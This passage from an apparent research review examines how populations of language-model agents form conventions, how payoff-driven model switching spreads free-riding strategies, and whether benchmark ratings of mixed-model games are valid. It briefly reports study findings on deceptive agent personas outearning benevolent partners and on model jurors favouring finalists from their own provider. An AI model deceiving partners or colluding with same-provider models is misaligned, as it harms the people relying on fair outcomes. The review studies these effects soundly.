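| 1,000 | 100% |

One or two lucky matches can decide which word a group of three adopts, but luck averages out in a population of a thousand, where even a slight bias in how players respond to their memories decides the result. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 players, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations failed to settle on one word for two of the eleven word pairs.

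*In Search of Machine Normativity* questions whether the result still counts as a norm above that size, because repeated runs under the same conditions then always produce the same result. In practice, a test with 24 players may give the wrong answer for a population of 1,000.

### Do models only recall how such games end?

Naming games are well known in the research literature, which is part of what language models learn from. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the players may therefore be reproducing published results. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also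 object that agreement is to be expected because the program's rule for keeping matched names makes later matches more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defending the rule as part of the standard game. They point out that agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee agreement across a population, because different pairs may settle on different names. When they asked the models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one. Players who kept their first successful name, as the models had recommended, would have prevented a general convention. They also cite the reversals by committed minorities and Llama 3.1's unprompted changes of letter, which a memorised ending would not produce.

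The reply is more convincing about the outcome than about the moves. A player can't learn from training data whether Q or M will win in this population, and a player that stuck to a remembered ending would not give way to a minority. But a model could have learned from the same literature to keep a name after a match and change it after a mismatch. That habit is enough to produce both a convention and its reversal, whether or not the player knows that a population exists. The convention would still arise from the interactions, even if the habit came from training.

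Players could also agree because they share a default for one of the names. To test this, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gave each player its own ordering of the ten names, instead of one ordering for all. Seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The shared ordering had therefore sped up agreement, but most models could agree without it. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for every player from the beginning, so list order cannot explain the conventions that formed in their experiment.

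### Whose convention wins in a mixed population?

Minegishi and colleagues put three models from the same family into one population, with eight players per model. The Claude population used Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", and each player's memory started with 20 copies of its model's label. In every interaction, one player said a label and the other added it to its memory, dropping the oldest entry. Players earned no points and were not asked to agree, but the prompt mentioned that both were naming the same thing, which may have hinted that they should agree.

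In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label won least often. In populations with only two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In populations of three similar-sized models from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, which is too close to an even split to identify a leader.

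A stronger model wins here because it follows the majority in its own memory more closely. Suppose a fraction m of a player's memory consists of one of two labels. Minegishi and colleagues describe the chance that the player says this label as

m + w × m × (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

where w measures how strongly the model exaggerates a majority. A player with w = 0 repeats labels in proportion to its memory. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the estimates of w are 2.91 for the largest model and 0.22 for the smallest. If 60% of the memory is one label, the large model says it 74% of the time and the small one 61%. Since every memory starts full of the player's own label, the large model keeps repeating that label for longer, and the other players hear it more often.

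The most influential model is therefore the one that conforms most, but it conforms to its own record. The same tendency should make a large model spread a weaker model's label if that label dominated its memory. This may explain why the smallest model's label won 7% to 9% of games in the three open-weight families. Because the estimates of w come from the same games they are meant to explain, they show that the account is consistent but not that it can predict a new population.

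Results could differ in a naming game with points, where a player has a reason to give up its own label. No experiment described here mixed models in that version, and Flint and colleagues left it to future work. Their results suggest that the pair "her" and "his" would be a good case to try. Populations of Phi-4 or Qwen players settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o or Llama players settled on "his", although single players of all four models started with nearly the same leaning. Tests of single players or uniform populations would not show which word a mixture of Phi-4 and GPT-4o would adopt.

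In groups that include both people and language models, the share of language models matters. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), when a group had only a few language models, they adapted to the people's way of describing things and helped the group agree. When language models made up most of the group, the group agreed on the models' expressions instead. At shares in between, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement became unstable.

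## Which models spread when successful ones are copied

In the naming games, players changed what they said. A population can also change when the people who run the players replace them, even if no model changes its behaviour. Suppose a firm uses Gemini to bargain over a shared budget, sees that another firm's Qwen agent earned more, and switches to Qwen. The population now has one more Qwen player, so it behaves a little more like Qwen.

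Users copy a whole model or prompt that has earned high payoffs, rather than a single move. This payoff-based selection can happen whether or not the models copy each other within a game. A model that ignores its partners can still spread if it earns more. Models that copy each other's moves exactly may all earn the same, which gives users no reason to switch. Some simulations make copying successful players a step of the game itself. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest a shared resource and then imitate peers with higher payoffs.

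### How users switch in the simulations

Both Huynh and colleagues and Willis and colleagues simulate switching with the Fermi rule. A user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other user and adopts that user's model with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The selection strength β determines how strongly payoffs affect a user's choice of model. With β = 1, a user adopts the other model in 50% of cases if the payoffs are equal, in about 73% if the other model earned one unit more, and in about 27% if it earned one unit less. Users therefore tend to adopt the model that earned more, but sometimes switch to one that earned less.

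The effect of β depends heavily on the units used to measure payoffs. Huynh and colleagues used the units of their game, where two players' average payoffs can differ by more than ten, and a gap that large makes switching almost certain. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0, the least a player could earn, to 1, the most, so even the largest possible gap leads to a switch only 73% of the time. Both studies set β to 1, but the first assumes users who are far more sensitive to payoffs.

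### From single switches to long-run shares

If one user tries a new model in a population where everyone else uses the same one, then after enough comparisons the new model either disappears or takes over the whole population. Such a takeover is called fixation. If new models arrive so rarely that each contest ends before the next begins, everyone uses the same model almost all the time. A model's long-run share is the fraction of time that everyone uses it.

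A simplified version of the collective-risk game shows how to calculate this. One model, the fair sharer, pays 2 in every round, as Gemini nearly always did in self-play. The other, the skipper, pays 2 in nine rounds and nothing in the last, as Qwen usually did. The risk p is 0.9, and the population is a single group of six. If the group includes a skipper, it misses the target, so a fair sharer earns 2.0 on average and a skipper earns 2.2. The skipper therefore leads by 0.2 in every mixture of the two.

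When a newcomer has a constant lead d in a population of N players, it takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−βd)) / (1 − e^(−βdN))

A lone skipper among fair sharers takes over the group 26% of the time, compared with 17% (1 in 6) for a newcomer with no lead. A lone fair sharer among skippers has a lead of −0.2 and takes over 9.5% of the time. If both models are equally likely to arrive, the skipper's long-run share is 26 / (26 + 9.5), or 73%. However, a group of six skippers earns only 2.2 per player, compared with 20 per player for six fair sharers.

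Alpha-Rank, which Huynh and colleagues mention, uses evolutionary dynamics to rank agents by long-run shares like these. The skipper, with 73%, would rank above the fair sharer, with 27%. A high rank means that a model is good at displacing others and hard to displace, but a population of that model may still do badly.

### Why the winner depends on the number of groups

Huynh and colleagues calculated this for their five models, using average payoffs from the self-play and mixed games. In a population of six, which forms a single group, Qwen had the largest long-run share. At p = 0.9, groups selected in this way would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if each of the five models were equally likely to fill the group. In a population of 30, where each player's five partners are drawn at random from the rest, Gemini had the largest share at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

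The simplified game shows why. In a population of one group, users can only compare players who shared the same result. The skipper made the whole group miss the target, itself included, but still finished 0.2 ahead of its partners. Users can't see what a group without a skipper earns.

If a seventh player joins but each game still has six seats, a population of one skipper and six fair sharers sometimes produces a group without the skipper. A fair sharer has a 1 in 6 chance of playing with only fair sharers. It earns 20 in that case and 2 otherwise, for an average of 5.0, while the skipper still earns 2.2. With two or more skippers among the seven, every group contains at least one, and skippers lead by 0.2 as before.

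For two models under the Fermi rule, the ratio of their long-run shares is e raised to the power of β times the sum of one model's leads over all the mixtures. With seven players, the fair sharer leads by 2.8 in one mixture and trails by 0.2 in the other five. The sum is 1.8, so its share is about six times the skipper's:

| Players in the population | Fair sharer's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 6 | 27% |
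| 7 | 86% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 30 | Almost 100% |

In the analysis of the real models, the winner also changed at seven or eight players.

Fair sharers are much better at resisting replacement than at spreading from a single player. A single fair sharer among 29 skippers takes over only about 1% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a newcomer that earns the same as the others, because fair sharers earn less than skippers until they make up half the population. A single skipper among 29 fair sharers has practically no chance of taking over, since it earns 2.2 while they average 16.9. The fair sharers' long-run share of almost 100% is therefore a poor guide to how long a population that starts with skippers would take to change.

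At low risk (p = 0.1), Qwen won in both population sizes. A skipper in a failed group earns 19.8 on average, almost as much as the 20 a fair sharer earns in a successful group. A fair sharer in a failed group earns 18. Users who see a group without skippers therefore have little reason to switch away from the skipper. Both models are poor choices at this risk, since players who paid nothing would average 36.

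Gemini and Qwen still won when the games were resampled, selection was stronger or populations were larger, but they did not always win when selection was weaker or one of the five models was removed. A model's share therefore depends on which alternatives users can switch to, even if those alternatives rarely win.

### Larger groups and selfish instructions

A larger population helped the fair sharer, but larger groups had the opposite effect in the simulations of Willis and colleagues. A population of 512 users chose among Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also prompted the model for either a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The models had written 512 strategies of each kind for each game.

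In every generation, the program formed random groups of 4 or 64 until all users had played four games of 20 rounds. Each user then compared total payoffs with one other user. A user who switched copied the other's model and instruction but got a new strategy of the same kind, because people usually can't see exactly what a peer's assistant does. Models and instructions also changed at random, each with a probability of 0.25% per generation.

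The users played three games. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The second was a collective-risk game in which everyone benefited in any round where at least half contributed. In the third, players harvested a resource that regrew unless they took too much. The next table shows the last 100 of 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at a game's lowest possible total payoff and 100% at its highest.

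| Game | Group size | Most common choice | Users with collective instructions | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | GPT, selfish (65%) | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, selfish (38%) | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, selfish (80%) | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Gemini, collective (43%) | 56% | 91% |
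| Shared resource | 64 | Claude, selfish (38%) | 19% | 15% |

With groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games and welfare collapsed, most starkly in the public goods game. When Willis and colleagues tested each model separately in that game, groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the lowest possible total, while Gemini's selfish strategies still cooperated enough to do well. Selection nevertheless favoured GPT's strategies, because a free-rider always earns more than the contributors in its group.

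Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups kept more cooperation because some of them happened to contain only collective players. If 40% of users give collective instructions, the chance that all three of a player's partners do so is 0.4³, or 6.4%. With 63 partners, the chance is practically zero. Groups of 64 drawn from the same population are much alike, so hardly any user sees what a cooperative group can earn. A seventh player helped the fair sharer for the same reason.

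Group size also changed the incentives in the public goods game. A contribution of 1 returned 0.5 to its giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Some of the difference may therefore arise because contributors lost more in the larger group, and a simulation that kept the return at 0.5 in both sizes could separate this effect from that of group size itself. In the collective-risk version, however, contributing reduced a player's payoff by the same amount in both sizes unless the contribution decided whether the group reached the threshold, and welfare still fell from 57% to 23%.

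### Cooperation does better in pairs

Selection appears to favor cooperation more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of three prompt styles. A population began with four players of each attitude and changed through a Moran process until only one attitude was left. In this process, players reproduce with a probability proportional to their payoff, and each copy replaces a random player.

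Across 500 runs, the cooperative attitude won more often than either of the others in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. But four of those ten wins were by two percentage points or less over the neutral attitude, and neutral narrowly won the other two combinations. The two attitudes often produced the same behaviour. With the direct prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative and neutral strategies always cooperated with each other, and they won 49% and 48% of runs respectively.

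The evidence that the aggressive attitude fails is stronger. It won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs had made no difference. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, for instance, earned about 1.1 points per round against cooperative ones, which earned 3 among themselves. In a two-player game, a cooperative strategy can stop cooperating with an exploiter and still cooperate with everyone else it meets. A player in a 64-member public goods game can't do this, because withholding its contribution hurts cooperators as well as free-riders.

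This protection depends on players reading each other's moves correctly. When the program reversed 10% of moves at random, the aggressive attitude won more often in all twelve combinations, and won 40% of runs in one of them. When eight of the twelve players also started with that attitude, it won 52% to 77% of runs.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the same contrast between pairs and groups. In their four-player cleaning game, a deceptive player earned more than its benevolent partners. In their prisoner's dilemma, the deceptive persona earned less than the neutral and benevolent ones against every type of partner. Under the replicator dynamics they used, a type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average, so selection in the prisoner's dilemma works against deception. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also lasted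 through 100 generations of evolving prompts among 50 GPT-4o players, though its stability depended heavily on the network connecting them.

None of these pair experiments shows which model would spread. Zúñiga Bolívar selected among attitudes written by one model at a time and left populations that mix models from several providers to future work.

### Selecting groups instead of players

If comparisons within a group reward free-riding, an operator can compare groups instead. In the simplified collective-risk game, a skipper scores 2.2 and its five partners score 2.0 each, so their group averages about 2.03 per player. A group of fair sharers averages 20. An operator who copied the most successful group, with all its models and prompts, would therefore copy the fair sharers.

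Huynh and colleagues report that in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. Whether individuals or groups are compared may therefore matter as much as which model is used. A company that runs a whole team of agents could apply group selection more easily than separate users, who each control one agent and care about its earnings.

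Experiments in which models rewrite prompts from one generation to the next need a control without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which the higher-earning half of each generation survived and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o. But if a model tends to write a slightly more cooperative strategy than the one it has just read, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. The market study therefore includes a neutral condition without selection. The simulations of Willis and colleagues don't have this problem, because random changes favoured neither instruction and users drew new strategies from a fixed collection.

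### Do users see payoffs and switch?

These results assume that users know what others earned and act on it. Neither Huynh and colleagues nor Willis and colleagues observed real users switching. Willis and colleagues say their model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and everything else people value besides payoffs, and they present the results as a guide to risks, not a forecast.

Huynh and colleagues selected on average payoffs, but users see the results of single games. At p = 0.9, the members of a group that misses the target keep their money in one game out of ten. A skipper then has 22 units, more than the 20 of a fair sharer whose group succeeded. If these two users compare single games under the Fermi rule, the fair sharer's user switches about 9% of the time. With average payoffs, that user would practically never switch. The fair-share model would still gain users overall,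 since the skipper's user switches in 91% of these comparisons. But skippers would get many more chances to enter a population than with average payoffs.

Users may also credit a model for results that depended on its partners. In a group with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units on average and so kept about 29.5 when the group reached its target. Another user who saw that result might adopt Luna, but in a group of six Luna players nobody overpays, and each player keeps 20 if they reach the target with equal payments.

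Switching costs are less of a threat to the conclusions. Suppose the effort of changing models offsets three units of earnings. With β = 1, the chance of moving to a model that earns one unit more falls from 73% to 12%, and to one that earns one unit less, from 27% to 2%. Users switch less often, but a larger proportion of their switches are improvements. A preference for one particular model, however, can reverse the outcome. The skipper's lead within a group is only 0.2 units, so a lower price, or any other advantage of the fair sharer that users value at more than that, would outweigh it.

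How sensitive users are to payoffs is probably the most important unknown, because some of the winners in the collective-risk game did not survive weak selection. Researchers could measure this sensitivity, β, by having people choose an agent, showing them what other people's agents earned, and letting them change agents between games. They could estimate β from how often people switched at each payoff gap. If half of the participants saw earnings from only the latest game and the other half saw an average over many games, comparing the two groups would also show how far luck misleads people.

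## What a ranking from a mixed-model game measures

Users who cannot compare earnings themselves may choose a model from a leaderboard instead. Several benchmarks have different models play the same games and list the models in order of their results. To choose an agent from such a list, a user has to accept an argument with three premises:

1. A model's score reflects how that model plays.
2. The model plays the same way whoever its partners are.
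3. The partners in the benchmark resemble those the model will meet in use.

If all three are true, the rank describes the model, and the user can expect similar results elsewhere. Earlier sections cast doubt on whether a model plays the same way regardless of who the other players are. Qwen Plus gave far more when grouped with four Claude players than with copies of itself, although most models in the collective-risk game played as usual in mixed groups. But a ranking can mislead even when no model changes how it plays.

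### The same players in the opposite order

This example uses the public goods game with 5 players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A generous player always gives 20, a free-rider always gives 0, and a copier gives the average of what the others give. Copiers playing only with each other could settle on any amount, so the example assumes they start at 10 and stay there. The mixed group in the table has two generous players, two free-riders and one copier. All earnings are per round, once contributions have settled.

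| The other four players | Generous player earns | Free-rider earns | Copier earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| The rest of the mixed group | 16 | 36 | 26 |
| Four generous players | 32 | 45.6 | 32 |
| Four free-riders | 6.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Four copiers | 32 | 20 | 26 |

The generous player ranks first in self-play and the free-rider last, but the order reverses in the mixed group. The generous player gave 20 tokens in both settings, and the free-rider gave nothing in either. Their scores changed because their partners gave different amounts, and each partner who gives 20 tokens adds 6.4 to everyone's earnings.

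The copier earns 32 beside four generous players and 20 beside four free-riders. This difference of 12 comes only from its partners, and it is as large as the gap between first and last place in self-play. The other two players' earnings each change by 25.6 between the same groups. The copier's earnings vary less because it gives more beside generous partners, which offsets part of what it gains from them. A stable score is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its partners.

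Imitation by the partners can also reverse the order. If the partners' contributions don't depend on what a player does, a free-rider earns 13.6 more than a generous player would with the same partners. With four copiers as partners, the generous player earns 12 more than the free-rider, because the copiers raise their contributions to 20 to match the generous player and lower them to 0 to match the free-rider. A benchmark that names the highest earner in each group the winner would not detect this advantage, because all five players tie in both groups, at 32 each in the generous player's and 20 each in the free-rider's.

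Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. The self-play scores are relevant to a company that fills all five seats with one model. A user who controls a single seat needs to know what the model earns when it plays with the players likely to fill the other four.

### What the rating formulas assume

Most leaderboards turn results into ratings, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Elo ratings come from chess. In the original system, players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose, and surprising results cause larger changes. The Bradley-Terry model uses all the results at once, so the order of the games does not matter. On the Elo scale, the probability that player i beats player j is

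1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ) / 400))

where r is a player's rating. A player rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of their games. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C in 76% of games.

This formula has one rating for each player and no term for the pairing, so it can account for an opponent's overall strength but not for an opponent that is unusually hard for one particular player. Suppose A, B and C play each other equally often, and A wins 70% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A. The best-fitting ratings are then equal, and they predict a 50% win rate in every pairing.

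The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to games with more than two players. Each player has a skill λ, and its chance of winning is

own λ / sum of all players' λ

A player with a skill of 6 facing six players with a skill of 1 wins half of its games. It is also six times as likely to win as any one of them, and this ratio stays the same whoever else is playing. All of these methods therefore assume that a player is equally strong in every group, which benchmark designers can test with data.

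### A benchmark in which the ratings mostly hold

The most thorough check of this kind is *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026). Ten models, from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, played 22 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining and Werewolves. In Werewolves, villagers try to identify a secret minority of werewolves. The schedule gave each model a balanced set of opponents and roles, and no model played itself. The overall ratings come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the 18 competitive games.

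The researchers compared how often each model won against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with what its rating predicted. In 21 of 25 cases, the two differed by no more than 2 percentage points. One of the larger gaps was for GPT-4o, which won 38% of its comparisons with GPT-5-mini instead of the predicted 42%. The researchers also refitted each model's rating using only the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models as opponents. The ratings, which span 200 points, moved by 8 points on average, enough to change the expected win rate by about one percentage point. A random fifth of the games also produced nearly the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

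For this pool and this mix of games, the overall order does not depend much on which opponents a model happened to face, which is evidence in favour of ratings. But the check grouped opponents by strength, whereas imitation, reciprocity and exploitation depend on how opponents play. It also combined 18 games, so a model could do better than expected against some opponents in one game and worse against them in another, and the total would not show it. In team games, one model filled every seat on a team, so the ratings contain no information about teams that mix models.

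The ranking also depends on the game. The ranking from the six hidden-role games, which made up 43% of the competitive games played, correlated at 0.96 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.47 for the four bluffing games and only 0.04 for the two economic games. The economic ranking is less reliable because it rests on two games, but He, Zhou and Sap calculate that noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.82. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three individual games. The overall ranking is therefore of little use for choosing an agent to bargain on someone's behalf.

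Self-play and mixed games gave conflicting results for werewolves. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but only 37% against villagers who also ran on GPT-5-mini. That was the lowest self-play rate of the ten models, so ranking werewolves by self-play alone would put GPT-5-mini last. Gemma 3 12B's werewolves won 90% of their self-play games. This does not contradict the Bradley-Terry formula, since GPT-5-mini's villagers were unusually good at finding werewolves. They cast 77% of their votes for one, compared with about 39% by chance.

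Removing the discussion phase from Werewolves changed the size of the gaps between models more than their order. Without discussion, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of games instead of 96%. Giving players a private turn to reason instead did not help, so the drop came from players no longer being able to share information. The order of the models stayed close to the leaderboard's, with a correlation of 0.91, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. A user whose agents cannot exchange messages could trust the order in this game but should expect much smaller differences.

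### When a relative score hides what players earn

A rating depends on what counts as a win, and in most of these games a player wins by earning more than the others. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players divide ten tokens, and both get nothing if an offer is rejected. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that left it with less than half, while GPT-4o accepted 22%. GPT-4o won 76% of its games, compared with 56% for GPT-5-mini. But a player that accepts four tokens loses the game and still ends up with four more than if it had rejected the offer, so a user who keeps the tokens might prefer GPT-5-mini despite its lower win rate.

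The problem is worse in games where players can all gain together. He, Zhou and Sap left four cooperation and coordination games out of the Elo ratings and reported win rates for them, meaning how often each model earned strictly more than another model in the same game. In their public goods game, GPT-5-mini did so in 69.1% of comparisons and Gemma 3 4B in none. In a standard linear version, the player who gives less earns more, so the most generous model would get the lowest win rate. The researchers note that these rates do not measure how often a group succeeded together.

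### Jurors who favour their own provider

In a larger game, a player's win can also depend on players who have already been eliminated. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players with anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, players talk privately in pairs, make a case for themselves and vote to remove someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 language models and estimated each one's skill with the Plackett-Luce model. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86.

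Murphy then looked at finals between models from different providers. Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if it came from their own provider, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. The analysis allowed for the general popularity of each provider's finalists. Results for separate providers were less certain:

| Provider of the finalist | Extra support from the same provider | p-value |
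|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | Below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly different from zero on its own. Players did not know which models the others were, so the votes cannot be a response to stated group identity, which affected conformity in judgement tasks. The explanation may be that models from one provider write in a similar style or look for the same qualities in a speech. An experimenter could test the effect of style by having another model rewrite every final speech in a neutral style before the vote.

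The Plackett-Luce model cannot represent such a preference, because its formula keeps the ratio between two players' chances the same whoever else is in the game. If eliminated players favour finalists from their own provider, a finalist's chances depend on who fills the other five seats. Murphy acknowledges that the result casts doubt on the scoring method.

Voters' tendency to choose finalists from their own provider could change the order of two models with similar skills. Suppose each of the five voters in a final is otherwise equally likely to choose either finalist. If two of them share a provider with one finalist and are 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose it, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%. With OpenAI's figure of 15.7 points, it rises to about 62%. This tendency could not account for GPT-5.5's lead, since that model won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while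 a player chosen at random would win 14%.

The mix of models in the pool still gives some providers an advantage. Eleven of the 49 models came from OpenAI, so its finalists were more likely than most to face a friendly voter. A provider could gain support for its best model by entering more models, even if the added ones never won a game.

### Opponents from outside the pool

The benchmark may not include the players a user's agent will meet. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) provides evidence on this from agents trained to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game in which players cannot see each other's cards. The ranked players were small neural networks trained for this one game. Two language models from outside this group, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 31B, played against them.

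Each pair of the 20 best agents played 2,000 games, and each agent played 200 games against each language model. An agent's rank in the pool did not predict its rank against the language models. The correlation was −0.12 when the pool was ranked by opponents beaten and −0.28 when it was ranked by Bradley-Terry ratings. The agents that finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the pool did best against the language models, winning 92.5% to 92.8% of their games. Those three had trained more often against fixed opponents, while most of the others had mainly played earlier versions of themselves. Agents trained mainly against earlier versions of themselves may have learned to beat players that play as they do, although Ananda Kumar did not test this explanation.

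The 20 agents were the best of 50, so they were close in strength, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Each result against a language model also has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order of neighbouring agents in that ranking is unreliable. The difference between the best and worst results, 92.8% and 82.5%, is too large to be chance. The agent that beat all 19 others in the pool came fourth against the language models, with 92.2%, so the pool ranking was not wrong about every agent.

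In the same tournament, no single ranking can match all the head-to-head results, because in 15% of all possible trios among the 20 agents, each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the remaining one. An agent's rank also depends on the measure. One agent came second by Bradley-Terry rating but ninth by opponents beaten, with 8 wins and 11 losses, because it won by wide margins and lost narrowly. Ananda Kumar recommends publishing at least a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outsiders, and saying which of them supports any headline claim.

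### Uneven schedules

Even inside the pool, models may face very different opponents. In the public goods game, each generous partner adds 6.4 to a player's earnings. A generous player will therefore earn more than a free-rider if the schedule gives it three more partners who are generous than the free-rider gets.

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) ranks 15 models by points per match in a war game between two models on a map that neither can fully see. Ricci warns that these averages are not directly comparable between models with different opponents. The models played 54 matches in total, between 3 and 15 each, so at least 51 of the 105 possible pairings never took place. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, but even that record is compatible with a true win rate as low as 59%.

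A Bradley-Terry fit, which does adjust for opponents, gave almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.99. Ricci says this agreement is expected and not reassuring, because both rankings come from the same few results. The formula can adjust for opponents' strength only if there are enough games to estimate it. Ricci recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the two models also swapping sides. For 15 models, that means at least 2,100 matches, which would cost about $3,600 at the study's prices.

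### Ratings that do not change when copies join

Even with a full and balanced schedule, the mix of models in the pool can still affect the ranking. Suppose three models play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so they tie. If two copies of the paper player join, the scissors player beats three opponents and loses to one. It moves into first place and the rock player falls to last, although none of the original three has changed how it plays.

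A rating is clone-invariant if adding a copy of a model leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, note that neither Elo nor a plain average has this property. Earlier ratings that do have it worked only for two players with directly opposed interests. Their own method works for any number of players and any payoffs, in three steps:

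1. Treat the choice of a model for each seat as a move in a larger game, with the payoffs that the benchmark measured for each combination.
2. Find a set of probabilities for the combinations under which nobody could earn more on average by committing one seat to a single model. If there are several, choose the one under which switching costs the most.
3. Rate each model by how much the payoff would change if someone switched to it. The best possible rating is zero, and all others are negative.

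Switching to a copy changes the payoff by the same amount as switching to the original, so the copy adds no new reason to switch and the ratings don't change.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Elo and a plain average produced nearly identical ratings. The new method tied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first place. Each was strong on different tasks, and the method does not assume that one kind of task matters more than another.

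Copies of tasks can distort ratings too, and developers may respond to the distortion. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would be rated highest. The models increasingly specialised in the skills common in the test prompts when Elo was used, but kept a wider range of skills under ratings similar to those of Marris and colleagues.

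A related problem affects the training of assistants. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that a standard method for learning from human preferences can change its scores for the same answers when a copy of one answer is added to the set. It is less clear how much copies matter in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested ranking methods on simulated data after adding eight copies to a set of eight agents, and a version of Elo was still among the better methods.

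Clone invariance would not solve most of the problems in mixed-model games. The method needs a payoff for every combination of players, and 49 models can fill seven seats in almost 86 million ways even if no model appears twice, but *Agent Island* had only 999 games. A new model is also rarely an exact copy of another from the same provider, and in *Agent Island* it might vote for that provider's other models. The method also doesn't reward players for helping their group. If one model earns at least as much as another with every possible set of partners, it must receive at least as high a rating, and a free-rider whose partners never react to it meets that condition.

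### What a benchmark should publish

A single rank cannot answer every question a user may have, but a few more figures would cover most of them. For the three players in the public goods example, they would look like this:

| | Generous player | Free-rider | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings in self-play | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| Earnings in the mixed group | 16 | 36 | 26 |
| Contribution when partners give 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
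| Response slope | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Added to partners' combined earnings | 25.6 | 0 | 12.8 |

The last row shows how each player compares with one who gives nothing when their partners are scripted to give 10 each. These figures show that the free-rider leads the mixed group while leaving its partners worse off, and that the copier's results will depend on who it plays with.

Self-play and mixed scores belong side by side, from games with the same rules and the same opportunities to exchange messages.

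Results by composition are harder to provide, since ten models can fill five seats in 2,002 ways. A benchmark could start with the 90 compositions in which one model joins four copies of another, plus ten for self-play. The mixed groups show how each model does when the other four players are all copies of another model, and how those copies respond to it.

Response slopes have to come from games with scripted partners, and the benchmark should also publish how much the model contributed at each amount the partners gave. A user who knows roughly what future partners will contribute can then look up how the model responds to that amount, even if those partners never took part in the benchmark.

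A ranking should list the group's earnings next to each player's own. A model that ranks first by taking from its partners is a poor choice for a company that runs the whole group, and it may also be a poor choice for a user whose partners can leave or retaliate. As with alpha-Rank, a model can rank high and still do badly once everyone adopts it.

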